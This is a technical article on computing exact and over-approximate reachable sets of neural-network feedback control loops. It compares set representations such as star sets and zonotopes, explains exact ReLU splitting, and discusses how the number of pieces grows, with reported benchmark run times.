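# Exact and over-approximate reachable sets of neural feedback loops, and how their representations grow

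## Reachable sets of a neural feedback loop and how they are stored

A neural feedback loop is a physical system whose control input comes from a neural network. The physical system, called the plant, may be a car, a drone or a heated building. At regular intervals the network receives the plant's state (positions, speeds, temperatures) and computes a control input, which moves the plant to a new state. Researchers have trained such networks to keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front and to steer aircraft away from collisions. Even an occasional wrong output is unacceptable in these tasks, and simulation covers only finitely many runs.

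Reachability analysis considers all runs from a region of initial states at once. Step by step, a verifier computes a set that contains every state the loop can enter, and checks whether that set contains any failure states. The set has infinitely many points, so the verifier stores it as a geometric object with a finite description. Much of the difficulty is that this description tends to grow with every control step, and simplifying it tends to add states that the loop can never reach.

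### The loop and its reachable set

The name "neural feedback loop" is the one that Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use; many other authors write "neural-network control system" and mean the same thing. In the simplest case that is still useful, time is discrete and the plant is affine:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + a + w_t, \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t).$$

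The vector $x_t$ holds the $n$ state variables and $u_t$ the control input. The matrices $A$ and $B$ and the offset $a$ describe the plant, and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value in a bounded set $W$. Each time step lasts one control period. The controller $\pi$ is a feedforward network of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative entry with zero, so a neuron with input $z$ outputs $\max(0, z)$. The output layer keeps its negative entries. The network is piecewise affine because $\pi$ is an affine map as long as no hidden neuron's input changes sign.

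The initial set $X_0$ and the unsafe set $U$ complete the problem. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a verification tool of that name, gives an example. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car with a control period of 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, between 59 and 62 metres behind another car, when the driver in front brakes. A state is unsafe if the gap is shorter than 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The verifier must determine whether any combination of starting positions and speeds in these ranges leads to an unsafe state within the next five seconds, or 50 control steps.

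The reachable set follows from a recursion:

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = \{A x + B\pi(x) + a + w : x \in R_t,\ w \in W\}.$$

The loop is safe for $T$ steps if and only if no $R_t$ with $t \le T$ has a point in common with $U$.

The same $x$ occurs twice in the recursion, and a verifier that treats the two occurrences as independent can over-approximate the reachable set. Take a plant with one state variable, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, the small network $\pi(x) = -\max(0, x)$, and initial states between 0 and 1. The controller cancels the state, so the loop is at 0 after one step from every starting point. If the verifier computes the range of the state, $[0,1]$, and the range of the control, $[-1,0]$, and adds the two, it gets $[-1,1]$. The value 1 in that interval comes from pairing state 1 with control 0, which never occurs in the loop. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for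 a version of this mistake, which lets the controller apply its extreme outputs at every state.

Describing the state and the control with the same variables solves this problem. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, write the state as $x = c + G\xi$ and, on the $i$-th affine piece of the network, the control as $\pi(x) = c_i + G_i\xi$, with one shared vector $\xi$. After $G$ is padded with zero columns to match $G_i$, the next state, leaving out the offset and the disturbance, is $(Ac + Bc_i) + (AG + BG_i)\xi$. In the one-variable example, the two terms in $\xi$ correctly cancel.

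### Plants that move between control steps

Most real plants obey a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$ rather than a matrix recursion. A digital controller acts only once per control period $\delta$, so the input stays constant from $i\delta$ to $(i+1)\delta$ while the state changes continuously. *ReachNN* (2019) defines the loop this way. The verifier must also cover the states between sampling instants, because a car can come too close to another halfway through a period. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes the usual procedure. In each cycle, the verifier computes the image of the current set under the network, adds the control inputs to the state as constant variables, and computes the reachable set of this extended system over one period.

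If $f$ is nonlinear, the reachable set is generally curved, so a finite union of polytopes can't represent it exactly. Zhang and Xu handle a nonlinear discrete-time plant by linearising it around a point and adding a set large enough to cover the second-order remainder. The result is larger than the true set even if the network is treated exactly. Other methods store curved sets directly, as polynomial zonotopes or as Taylor models, which are polynomials in the initial state with an interval for the error. According to *POLAR* (2021), Taylor models are meant to track how the reachable set depends on the initial set, which is the pairing problem of the previous example extended over many control steps.

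### Exact, sound, tight and small

A computed set is exact if it equals the reachable set and sound if it contains the reachable set. A sound set with extra states is an over-approximation, and the excess is called its conservatism. The set is tight if the excess is little. A set is small if it can be stored with few pieces, generators or constraints, regardless of how tight it is. For example, a box around a curved set of states needs only $2n$ numbers but may be very loose, while a union of ten thousand polytopes may be exact but too large to propagate to the next step.

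An exact reachable set can prove a loop either safe or unsafe. The loop is safe if the set misses the unsafe set. If the two overlap, the loop is unsafe, because every point of an exact set is the end of some real run, and Tran and colleagues can trace the overlapping points back to the complete set of initial states that cause the violation. An over-approximation can only prove safety. If it misses the unsafe set, so does the exact set inside it, but if it overlaps the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive because the overlap may contain only states the loop cannot reach. In that case, NNV simulates the loop from 1,000 random initial states and reports "unsafe" if a run fails and "unknown" otherwise.

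*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the uninformative case arises within ten steps. The plant has two state variables and alternates between two linear modes, and the network has four hidden neurons. After each step, the method replaces the reachable set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. Over five steps the result stays clear of a square unsafe region, which proves the loop safe for those steps. Over ten steps it overlaps the region, so the verdict is "uncertain". None of 400 simulated trajectories enters the region, so the loop may well be safe, but the stored set is too loose to prove it.

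The exact set gives the stronger verdict but requires more checks. Zhang and Xu test each contact between a stored piece and an unsafe region with one linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For $N$ unsafe regions and $T$ steps, an over-approximation with one piece per step needs $NT$ linear programs, while the exact set needs $N(n_1 + \dots + n_T)$, where $n_t$ is the number of pieces at step $t$.

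Exact reachable sets can be computed only for a limited class of loops. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, recall that a ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra. An affine or piecewise affine plant preserves this property, so the reachable set after any fixed number of steps has a finite exact description. NNV's exact mode accordingly covers discrete-time linear plants with piecewise linear activation functions, while nonlinear plants, continuous time and smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid require over-approximation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still describes NNV's exact method as often infeasible for very large networks. These statements do not account for floating-point rounding, which a strict proof would also have to bound.

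The number of steps has to be fixed in advance. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a loop whose plant copies the control input into the next state. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers simulates one instruction of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can increase, decrease and test two whole numbers. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a given state then amounts to deciding whether the machine ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. For nonlinear plants, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the safety problem is undecidable whatever the controller, and therefore aims for a sound set that is as tight as possible.

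An exact reachable set is also exact only for the model, which may differ from the real car. Tran and colleagues obtained their linear cruise-control model by dropping a friction term with coefficient 0.0001. When the lead car starts at 29 to 30 metres per second, the linear model is safe, but restoring the friction term leads to a safety violation. This may be because the network was trained on the linear model.

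### Four ways to store a convex set

A small set from an example in Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, is enough to show the main forms. It is the parallelogram with corners $(2,2)$, $(0,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(0,-2)$, with the part where $3x_1 + x_2 > 3$ cut off. This leaves a pentagon with corners $(0,2)$, $(\tfrac13,2)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(-2,-2)$. In the drawing, the letter o fills the pentagon and dots fill the removed corner.

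```
 x2
  2 |                ooo..............
    |              ooooooo..........
  1 |            oooooooooo.......
    |          ooooooooooooo....
  0 |        ooooooooooooooooo
    |      ooooooooooooooooo
 -1 |    ooooooooooooooooo
    |  ooooooooooooooooo
 -2 |ooooooooooooooooo
    -2      -1       0       1       2   x1
```

The most direct description lists the sides. A polytope in half-space form is the set $\{x : Hx \le f\}$, with one row of $H$ and one entry of $f$ for each side. The pentagon is

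$$x_2 \le 2,\quad -x_2 \le 2,\quad 2x_1 - x_2 \le 2,\quad -2x_1 + x_2 \le 2,\quad 3x_1 + x_2 \le 3.$$

A star set describes the points indirectly, through weights on a few vectors:

$$\{c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m : C\alpha \le d\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre, the $v_j$ are basis vectors, and the inequalities $C\alpha \le d$, called the predicate, restrict the weights rather than the points. For the pentagon, $c = (0,0)$, $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (1,2)$, and the weights satisfy $-1 \le \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \le 1$ and $3\alpha_1 + 5\alpha_2 \le 3$. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) proves that every convex polyhedron can be written in this form.

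In a zonotope each weight moves freely between $-1$ and $1$:

$$\{c + G\xi : -1 \le \xi_i \le 1\}.$$

The columns of $G$ are the generators, and the order is the number of generators divided by the dimension. The uncut parallelogram is the zonotope of order 1 with generators $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. No zonotope equals the pentagon, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre and the pentagon has no such symmetry. A verifier restricted to zonotopes could keep the parallelogram as a sound enclosure. Its area is 8, about 26 percent more than the pentagon's $6\tfrac13$.

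A constrained zonotope removes the symmetry by adding linear equations for the factors:

$$\{c + G\xi : -1 \le \xi_i \le 1,\ F\xi = b\}.$$

A constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope. For the pentagon, Raghuraman and Koeln keep the two generators, add a third equal to $(0,0)$, and impose the equation $3\xi_1 + 5\xi_2 + 5.5\xi_3 = -2.5$. Since its generator is zero, the third factor acts only as a slack variable. At $\xi_3 = -1$ the equation becomes $3\xi_1 + 5\xi_2 = 3$, which is the line of the cut. At $\xi_3 = 1$ it becomes $3\xi_1 + 5\xi_2 = -8$, which only the opposite corner $(-2,-2)$ satisfies. Values of $\xi_3$ between $-1$ and $1$ give the rest of the pentagon.

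The half-spaces require 15 stored numbers, the star set 21 (with the bounds on the weights written out as inequalities), the constrained zonotope 12 and the looser zonotope 6. These differences are unimportant for a pentagon but begin to matter when the verifier repeatedly applies operations to the set.

### What each operation costs

A control step uses three operations on sets. The network's weight matrices and the plant's matrices are applied as affine maps. A disturbance is included through a Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another. A ReLU neuron that can be either active or inactive requires intersecting the set with a half-space, because the network follows a different affine map on each side.

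| Representation | Affine map | Minkowski sum | Cut by a half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space polytope | Cheap if invertible; otherwise costly | Number of half-spaces can grow exponentially | One more inequality |
| Star set | Same size | Basis vectors and inequalities add up | One more inequality |
| Zonotope | Same size | Generators add up | Result is generally not a zonotope |
| Constrained zonotope | Same size | Generators and equations add up | One more generator and one more equation |

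The half-space form makes cuts easy but the other two operations hard. A layer of a network usually changes the dimension, so the verifier cannot simply substitute an inverse map into the inequalities. The method in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) converts the polytope to a list of its corners, maps the corners, and converts back. Since a box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ sides but $2^n$ corners, the computation this takes grows quickly with dimension. Minkowski sums are hard even without this conversion, because they can produce a very large number of sides. A zonotope in six dimensions with 20 generators in general position needs only 120 numbers for its generators, but it has 31,008 sides, two for every choice of five generators. Storing the corners instead makes maps and sums efficient, but *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation*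 (2019) points out that efficient intersections need the half-spaces.

Star sets and constrained zonotopes avoid this conflict because an affine map changes only the centre and the vectors, leaving the predicate or the equations as they are. This also keeps state and control together, because the same weights still describe the plant's state after the network has processed a star set. Xiang and colleagues call the result of their polytope recursion exact, but it is exact only if each control value stays attached to its own state during the computation. Two years later Tran and colleagues, including several of the same people, report that propagating polyhedra around the loop can make the set very conservative, and that star sets with shared weights avoid the problem.

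The entry for cuts of star sets assumes that the predicates are linear inequalities, as they are in verifiers for ReLU networks. Antal and colleagues show that the half-space $h^\top x \le g$ then becomes the inequality $(h^\top V)\alpha \le g - h^\top c$ on the weights, where $V$ is the matrix of basis vectors. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, tabulate the same operations and find no closed formula for intersecting star sets, but they allow arbitrary logical predicates.

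At every neuron, the verifier must check whether the input can be both negative and positive over the stored set. For a zonotope, this takes only a short sum. The hyperplane $h^\top x = g$ meets the zonotope exactly when $|g - h^\top c| \le \sum_i |h^\top g_i|$, where $c$ is the center and the $g_i$ are the generators. For the parallelogram and its cut, this inequality is $3 \le 8$. For a star set or a constrained zonotope, finding the smallest and largest values of the input takes a linear program each, whose size grows with the generators and constraints from earlier cuts. If the verifier skips the linear programs and uses the sum test instead, the test can report that a hyperplane meets the zonotope even when the equations keep the constrained zonotope away from it. The verifier then stores a generator and an equation for a cut that removes nothing.

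### What a control step adds to the stored set

The plant's affine map does not enlarge the representation of a star set or a zonotope, but adding the disturbance at each step does. For example, with two state variables and an initial box and a disturbance box of two generators each, the zonotope would have 102 generators after 50 steps, an order of 51, even if the controller were linear.

When the input to one of the network's neurons can take both signs over the current set, the exact method splits the set in two and passes both parts on, each with its own constraint. A single convex set cannot represent this union, so the verifier either keeps a list of convex sets or uses a representation such as the hybrid zonotope, in which some factors take only the values $-1$ and $1$. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses hybrid zonotopes to store the closed loop.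 Xiang and colleagues observe that the number of polytopes grows so fast that long time intervals become intractable. Zhang and Xu report exponential growth in both the number of constrained zonotopes and their order.

Each control step therefore adds information about which states the loop can reach, and the verifier has to store it, merge it with the existing description, or discard it. Merging and discarding are sound only if the new set still covers every reachable state, so they usually add states that the loop cannot reach. At the next step, the verifier sends those extra states through the network and the plant along with the reachable ones. This raises the question of how much detail a verifier can discard, and over how many steps, before the remaining set is too loose to prove anything.

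## Exact reachability by splitting at ReLU neurons

An exact verifier has to split the current set at every neuron whose input can be positive or negative over that set. The procedure can be written in a few lines, and the computation it needs depends almost entirely on how many pieces it produces.

### The algorithm, neuron by neuron

A star set has a centre $c$, a basis matrix $V$ and inequalities $C\alpha \le d$ on the weights $\alpha$, and a layer has a weight matrix $W$ and a bias $b$.

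1. Apply the layer's affine map, which replaces $c$ by $Wc + b$ and $V$ by $WV$.
2. For neuron $i$, find the smallest value $l_i$ and the largest value $u_i$ of its input over the set, with one linear program for each.
3. If $l_i \ge 0$, leave the set as it is.
4. If $u_i \le 0$, set entry $i$ of $c$ and row $i$ of $V$ to zero.
5. If $l_i < 0 < u_i$, the neuron is unstable. Make two copies of the set. The active copy receives the inequality $-V_i\alpha \le c_i$, where $V_i$ is row $i$ of $V$. The inactive copy receives $V_i\alpha \le -c_i$, and its entry and row $i$ become zero.
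6. Go on to the next neuron with every piece obtained so far.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues illustrate the first cut in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, using the square $-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$ and a layer with two neurons. The half with $x_1 \ge 0$ stays a rectangle, while the other half collapses to the segment from $(0,-1)$ to $(0,1)$. The second neuron then cuts both pieces again. The result is the square from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, one segment on each axis, and the origin.

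The small square alone covers all the outputs, because the other three pieces lie inside it. In a feedback loop, the verifier still needs all four pieces, because each comes from a different quarter of the original square and the plant combines each output with the states that produced it. The star set keeps this link between states and outputs in its weights. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) close the loop by combining the state set with each control piece through the shared weights, as Zhang and Xu do with constrained zonotopes. Each resulting piece of the next state set keeps the inequalities of its control piece, which include those of the state set and so select exactly the states that lead to that control piece.

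Without disturbances, the number of weights never changes. After any number of steps, the weights of a piece still describe initial states, and its inequalities select those whose trajectories share the same sequence of neuron signs.

### Why star sets are cheaper than polytopes

Xiang and colleagues represent sets as polytopes in half-space form and process a whole layer at once. For a layer of $N$ neurons, they list all $2^N$ patterns of active and inactive neurons. For each pattern, they add one inequality per neuron to the incoming polytope to keep only the inputs that produce it, then map those inputs through the layer. Their algorithm does not check which neurons are stable, so it works through every mixed pattern for every incoming polytope, including patterns that no input produces. This is manageable in their example, which has four hidden neurons and therefore 16 patterns, but a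 layer of 50 neurons has about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ patterns.

The polyhedron method in NNV avoids this enumeration by checking the neurons one at a time. According to Tran and colleagues in the NNV paper, it is still slow because affine maps of polyhedra take a lot of computation. Setting an inactive neuron's output to zero is one of the slow maps, because it flattens the set along one axis and so has no inverse. With a star set, the verifier only overwrites one row with zeros.

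Tran and colleagues compared the two exact methods on the ACAS Xu networks, 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They ran both methods on the same 90 processor cores for 17 combinations of network and safety property. The polyhedron method exceeded its one-hour limit in seven of them. In the other ten, star sets were between 36 and 80 times as fast. Both methods cut at the same places, so star sets are faster because they need less computation for each piece.

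Star sets shift the computational burden to the linear programs in step 2, which take longer to solve as the inequalities accumulate. In the same experiments, computing the reachable set took about 95 percent of the verification time on average, and checking it against the unsafe region took the rest.

### How many pieces there can be

Each neuron at most doubles the number of pieces. A network with $N$ hidden neurons therefore produces at most $2^N$ pieces from one convex set, and $k$ control steps produce at most

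$$(2^N)^k = 2^{Nk}.$$

This bound ignores geometry. A neuron in the first hidden layer cuts the state space along a hyperplane, and $N$ hyperplanes in a space of low dimension cannot produce all $2^N$ combinations of sides. Let $r(N,n)$ be the largest number of regions into which $N$ hyperplanes can divide an $n$-dimensional space. When the last hyperplane is added, the other $N-1$ divide it into at most $r(N-1,n-1)$ parts, and each part splits one existing region in two. Hence

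$$r(N,n) = r(N-1,n) + r(N-1,n-1), \qquad r(0,n) = r(N,0) = 1.$$

This is the recursion of Pascal's triangle, summed over the first $n+1$ entries of a row:

$$r(N,n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{N}{i}.$$

For two state variables and 20 neurons, the sum is $1 + 20 + 190 = 211$, while $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576.

The same count applies at the next step, because each piece is again a convex set in the same two-dimensional state space. A loop with one hidden layer of 20 neurons has at most $211^k$ pieces after $k$ steps. For ten steps this is about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$, compared with $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ from the cruder bound. Low dimension reduces the base of the exponential, but the bound still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

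For a deeper network, the bound has one factor per hidden layer. The pieces that enter the second layer are affine images of $n$-dimensional sets, so they have at most $n$ dimensions even if they lie in a 50-dimensional space. The second layer's hyperplanes can therefore cut each piece into at most $r(N_2,n)$ parts, where $N_2$ is the number of neurons in that layer. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is $2{,}369{,}936^6$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$.

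Each piece also takes more memory to store. Every cut adds one inequality, so a piece that starts with $p$ inequalities has at most $p + Nk$ after $k$ steps. With 20 neurons, 50 steps and an initial square, a two-dimensional piece can have up to 1,004 inequalities. Most of them are redundant, meaning that the others imply them. Even in a single step, 20 lines in general position form 400 edges and 211 regions. Each edge borders two regions, so a region has 3.8 sides on average, although the algorithm stores up to 20 inequalities for it.

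### Running the loop as one deep network

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, consider ReLU networks that map each state directly to the next. Running such a network $k$ times is the same as running one network with $kN$ hidden neurons, made of $k$ copies joined end to end. The last layer of each copy is affine, so it merges with the first affine map of the next copy.

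A loop with a separate affine plant takes the same form if the network also carries the state past the controller. Because the reachable set over $k$ steps is bounded, there is a constant $M$ for which every state variable $x_i$ satisfies $x_i + M \ge 0$. An extra neuron in each hidden layer can then compute $\max(0, x_i + M)$, and the next affine map subtracts $M$. These extra neurons are always active, so they cause no cuts. The cruise controller described earlier has five layers of 20 neurons, so 50 control steps correspond to a network with 250 layers and 5,000 neurons, not counting those that carry the state. Analysing a small controller over many steps can therefore be as hard as analysing a single pass through a very deep network.

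The equivalence also allows the pieces to be computed one at a time. Vincent and Schwager run the network on one initial state to see which neurons are active. This activation pattern determines one inequality per neuron, and together the inequalities describe the region of initial states that share the pattern. Linear programs identify which inequalities form the region's sides. Crossing a side changes the activation of the neurons that define it, which gives the neighbouring region's pattern, and the search continues until it has covered the initial set. It finds the same regions as cutting layer by layer.

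### The tent map: many pieces, one interval

The exponential growth in $k$ can occur even with two neurons and one state variable. Let the controller be

$$u = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max\left(0, x - \tfrac12\right),$$

let the plant copy the control input into the next state, and let the initial set be the interval $[0,1]$. On this interval the first neuron is always active. The second neuron switches at $\tfrac12$, so the next state is $2x$ up to that point and $2 - 2x$ beyond it. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent.

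The first step cuts the interval at $\tfrac12$. The left half stretches to $[0,1]$, and the right half stretches to $[0,1]$ in reverse order. Both pieces again contain states on either side of $\tfrac12$, so the second step cuts both. In terms of the initial state $\alpha$, the stored pieces are:

| Initial states | After one step | After two steps | Range after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 \le \alpha \le \tfrac14$ | $2\alpha$ | $4\alpha$ | $[0,1]$ |
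| $\tfrac14 \le \alpha \le \tfrac12$ | $2\alpha$ | $2 - 4\alpha$ | $[0,1]$ |
| $\tfrac12 \le \alpha \le \tfrac34$ | $2 - 2\alpha$ | $4\alpha - 2$ | $[0,1]$ |
| $\tfrac34 \le \alpha \le 1$ | $2 - 2\alpha$ | $4 - 4\alpha$ | $[0,1]$ |

After $k$ steps there are $2^k$ pieces, each equal to the whole interval $[0,1]$, so their union is still $[0,1]$. After 50 steps the exact algorithm would hold about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ copies of this interval, although two numbers are enough to describe it.

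Unlike the interval, the pieces contain the map from each initial state to its final state. Suppose that states above 0.9 are unsafe and the verifier has to find every initial state that leads to an unsafe state after ten steps. The graph of the ten-step map has 512 peaks, so the answer consists of 512 separate intervals. The interval is enough to check whether the loop can reach an unsafe state, because the next reachable set depends only on the current one.

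In this case, merging the pieces into a single interval is lossless. In general, we rarely know in advance that the union of the pieces is convex, and merging them by a convex hull or a box usually adds unreachable states. Searching for duplicates also helps little, because two pieces in a typical loop overlap without being equal. Still, the example shows that a large number of pieces is not evidence that the reachable set has a complicated shape, although this is commonly inferred.

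### Measured piece counts

Published counts are far below the bounds. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to imitate the time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables. They count the network's regions for one step and for ten. Tran and colleagues give the number of star sets for one ACAS Xu network over a limited box of inputs.

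| Network | Hidden neurons | Bound $2^N$ | Bound by layers | Measured pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, one step | 40 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 44,521 | 248 |
| Van der Pol, ten steps | 400 | $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{46}$ | 33,946 |
| ACAS Xu, one pass | 300 | $2.0 \times 10^{90}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ | 421 |

For the oscillator, ten times as many steps produce 137 times as many regions. If the count had been multiplied by 248 at every step, it would have exceeded $10^{23}$. The observed growth is closer to quadratic in the number of steps. This agrees with a rule of thumb cited by Vincent and Schwager, that the number of regions grows roughly like $N^n$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $n$ is the number of inputs. The rule gives 1,600 regions for one step and 160,000 for ten, and the measured counts are 16 and 21 percent of these values. Two measurements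 on one system cannot establish a growth law, and the tent map violates the rule because it has one input and $2k$ neurons after $k$ steps, but $2^k$ pieces. Vincent and Schwager also note that nobody has shown how to estimate the count accurately without listing the regions.

Even this kind of growth can lead to long computations. The largest example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images. One network replaces the camera, another computes the rudder angle, and a third predicts the motion. Although the combined loop has only two state variables, the distance from the centreline and the heading error, a single step has 93,298 regions. Listing them took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region.

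Tran and colleagues report run times over many steps for a braking system. The car starts 97 to 97.5 metres from an obstacle and approaches it at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. A controller with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons chooses the braking force, and a second network with 80 neurons converts that force into an acceleration. The table below gives the run times of the exact star method on a four-core computer. The last column is for a variant that replaces all pieces with one box after every step.

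| Steps | Exact method, total (s) | Exact method, per added step (s) | One box per step, total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.47 | 2.5 | 10.07 |
| 10 | 32.24 | 4.0 | 21.09 |
| 20 | 162.95 | 13.1 | 42.86 |
| 30 | 400.13 | 23.7 | 63.98 |
| 40 | 532.1 | 13.2 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 831 | 29.9 | 104.44 |

The variant with one set per step takes about two seconds for every step. The exact method starts at a similar time per step and reaches about 30 seconds, with a drop between steps 30 and 40. Time is only an indirect measure of the number of pieces, since linear programs with more inequalities also take longer. But the last steps took about 12 times as long as the first, whereas doubling at every step would have made them take trillions of times as long. The growth is probably mild largely because the initial set is small, at half a metre by 0.3 metres per second.

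A larger input set generally makes more neurons unstable, which can sharply increase run time. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, applied the exact method to VGG19, a large image-recognition network, with sets of slightly altered photographs of a bell pepper. In one case, doubling the width of the set raised the run time from 234 to 1,770 seconds. The related network VGG16 took about 64 seconds for both widths, presumably because the wider set made few additional neurons unstable. Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects performance more than any other factor, and that every method they know of, including their own, handles large networks only when the input set is small.

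The method can run out of memory or time on much smaller networks if the input set is wide in many directions. Tran and colleagues tried to find how much an image of a handwritten digit can change before a classifier might misread it, with all 784 pixels varying independently. For a network with 140 neurons, less than half the size of an ACAS Xu network, the computation ran out of memory once each pixel could vary by more than 0.0058. On four networks with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it did not finish within an hour.

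### When the splitting stops

A piece splits only if some neuron is unstable over it, so the number of pieces stays constant once every neuron is stable over every piece. The earlier one-variable loop, $x_{t+1} = x_t - \max(0, x_t)$, reaches this point after one step. Starting from $[-1,1]$, the algorithm cuts at 0. The right half moves to the single state 0 and the left half remains $[-1,0]$. Neither piece now has states on both sides of 0, so the number of pieces stays at two.

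More generally, splitting ends if the loop contracts into one affine region. Suppose the loop has no disturbance and has an equilibrium in the interior of a region where the next state is $Cx + d$ and all eigenvalues of $C$ have magnitude below 1. Then the region contains a polytope around the equilibrium that the state never leaves once it enters. Once all pieces are inside this polytope, no neuron changes sign over any of them again. The pieces keep shrinking towards the equilibrium, but the algorithm still stores all of them.

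Vincent and Schwager construct such polytopes around the two stable equilibria of the taxiing aircraft and work backwards to find the states that reach them within 51 steps. For any initial set inside the resulting regions, the exact algorithm stops splitting by step 51. It may already have accumulated many pieces by then, since just describing the two regions takes 13,805 polyhedra.

Contraction does not guarantee that the number of pieces stops growing if the equilibrium lies on a boundary between regions. For example, suppose a plant with two state variables rotates the state by one radian around the origin and shrinks it by 10 percent at every step. The controller has a single neuron with input $x_1$ and output weight zero, so it does not affect the motion. Starting from a square around the origin, the algorithm cuts along the line $x_1 = 0$ at every step. Because the state rotates, each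 cut corresponds to a new line through the origin in the initial square, so there are $2k$ pieces after $k$ steps. The number of pieces keeps growing linearly, even though the reachable set at every step is a single, ever smaller square.

A disturbance can also restart the splitting, because it enlarges every piece at every step and can push a piece back across a boundary. The number of pieces then stops growing permanently only if the set in which the loop settles, including the effect of the disturbance, fits inside one region. The tent map, by contrast, keeps splitting because it doubles the length of every piece after each cut, so every piece crosses the boundary again.

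### What pruning and parallel computation change

Several kinds of pruning reduce the work without affecting exactness. The most basic is to discard empty pieces. The published star algorithm computes the ranges of all neurons once, at the start of a layer. After the first neuron splits the set, the second may be stable over one of the two parts, and splitting that part produces an empty piece that a further linear program can detect. Discarding empty pieces shortens the list from $2^{Nk}$ to the number of sign patterns that occur, but cannot shorten it further.

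The search for unstable neurons can also be made much faster. For a layer with a $224 \times 224$ image in 32 channels, Tran and colleagues estimate that computing exact ranges for all entries would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per linear program. They first compute a rough range for each entry from the ranges of the weights alone. This range contains the true one, so if it lies on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, and only the remaining neurons need linear programs. NNV applies the same idea to ordinary networks. Using four cores, Tran and colleagues checked one safety property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks in 1,371 seconds, or about 30 seconds per network. The earlier version took about 25 seconds per network to check the same property on 11 of the networks, using 90 cores. The machines also differ, so solving fewer linear programs does not explain the whole improvement.

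Removing redundant inequalities shortens the description of each piece and speeds up later linear programs, but it doesn't change the number of pieces. To test an inequality $a^\top x \le b$, the verifier maximises $a^\top x$ subject to all the others and drops the inequality if the maximum does not exceed $b$. This takes one linear program per inequality, but Vincent and Schwager found that a quick comparison with a bounding box can identify up to 90 percent of the redundant ones beforehand.

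The region-by-region search completes the reachable set one piece at a time, so a verifier that does not need the whole set can stop at the first unsafe piece and leave the remaining regions unexplored. On two ACAS Xu networks that violate a safety property, this search took 0.01 seconds, while the fastest exact layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. On two networks that satisfy the property, it had to examine every region and took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

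The search can also skip regions when it works backwards from a target set and the loop is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. The states that lead into a connected target then form a connected set, so the search only has to check the neighbours of regions already found to lead there. For ten steps of the oscillator, this reduced the search from 33,946 regions to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. The tent map is not a homeomorphism, since two different states lead to almost every next state.

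The exact method runs well in parallel because each piece can be processed independently. For one ACAS Xu network, Tran and colleagues report 790 seconds on one core, 80 seconds on ten, and 31 seconds on ninety. The star method was about 19 times as fast on average as Reluplex, an older exact verifier based on logical satisfiability, but it used 90 cores and Reluplex did not run in parallel. Reluplex took 653 seconds on this network, slightly less than the star method took on a single core.

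More processors reduce the time by at most a constant factor, and how many more steps that allows depends on how fast the number of pieces grows. If the number doubles at every step, as in the tent map, ten times the computing power extends the analysis by about three steps. If it grows with the square of the number of steps, as the oscillator's counts suggest, ten times the computing power allows roughly three times as many steps. Memory is a separate limit, which a parallel run on the 140-neuron digit classifier reached. The region-by-region search uses less memory because it moves finished pieces to external storage and keeps only their activation patterns in memory, but the list of patterns still grows with the number of pieces.

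## Merging pieces and relaxing ReLU neurons

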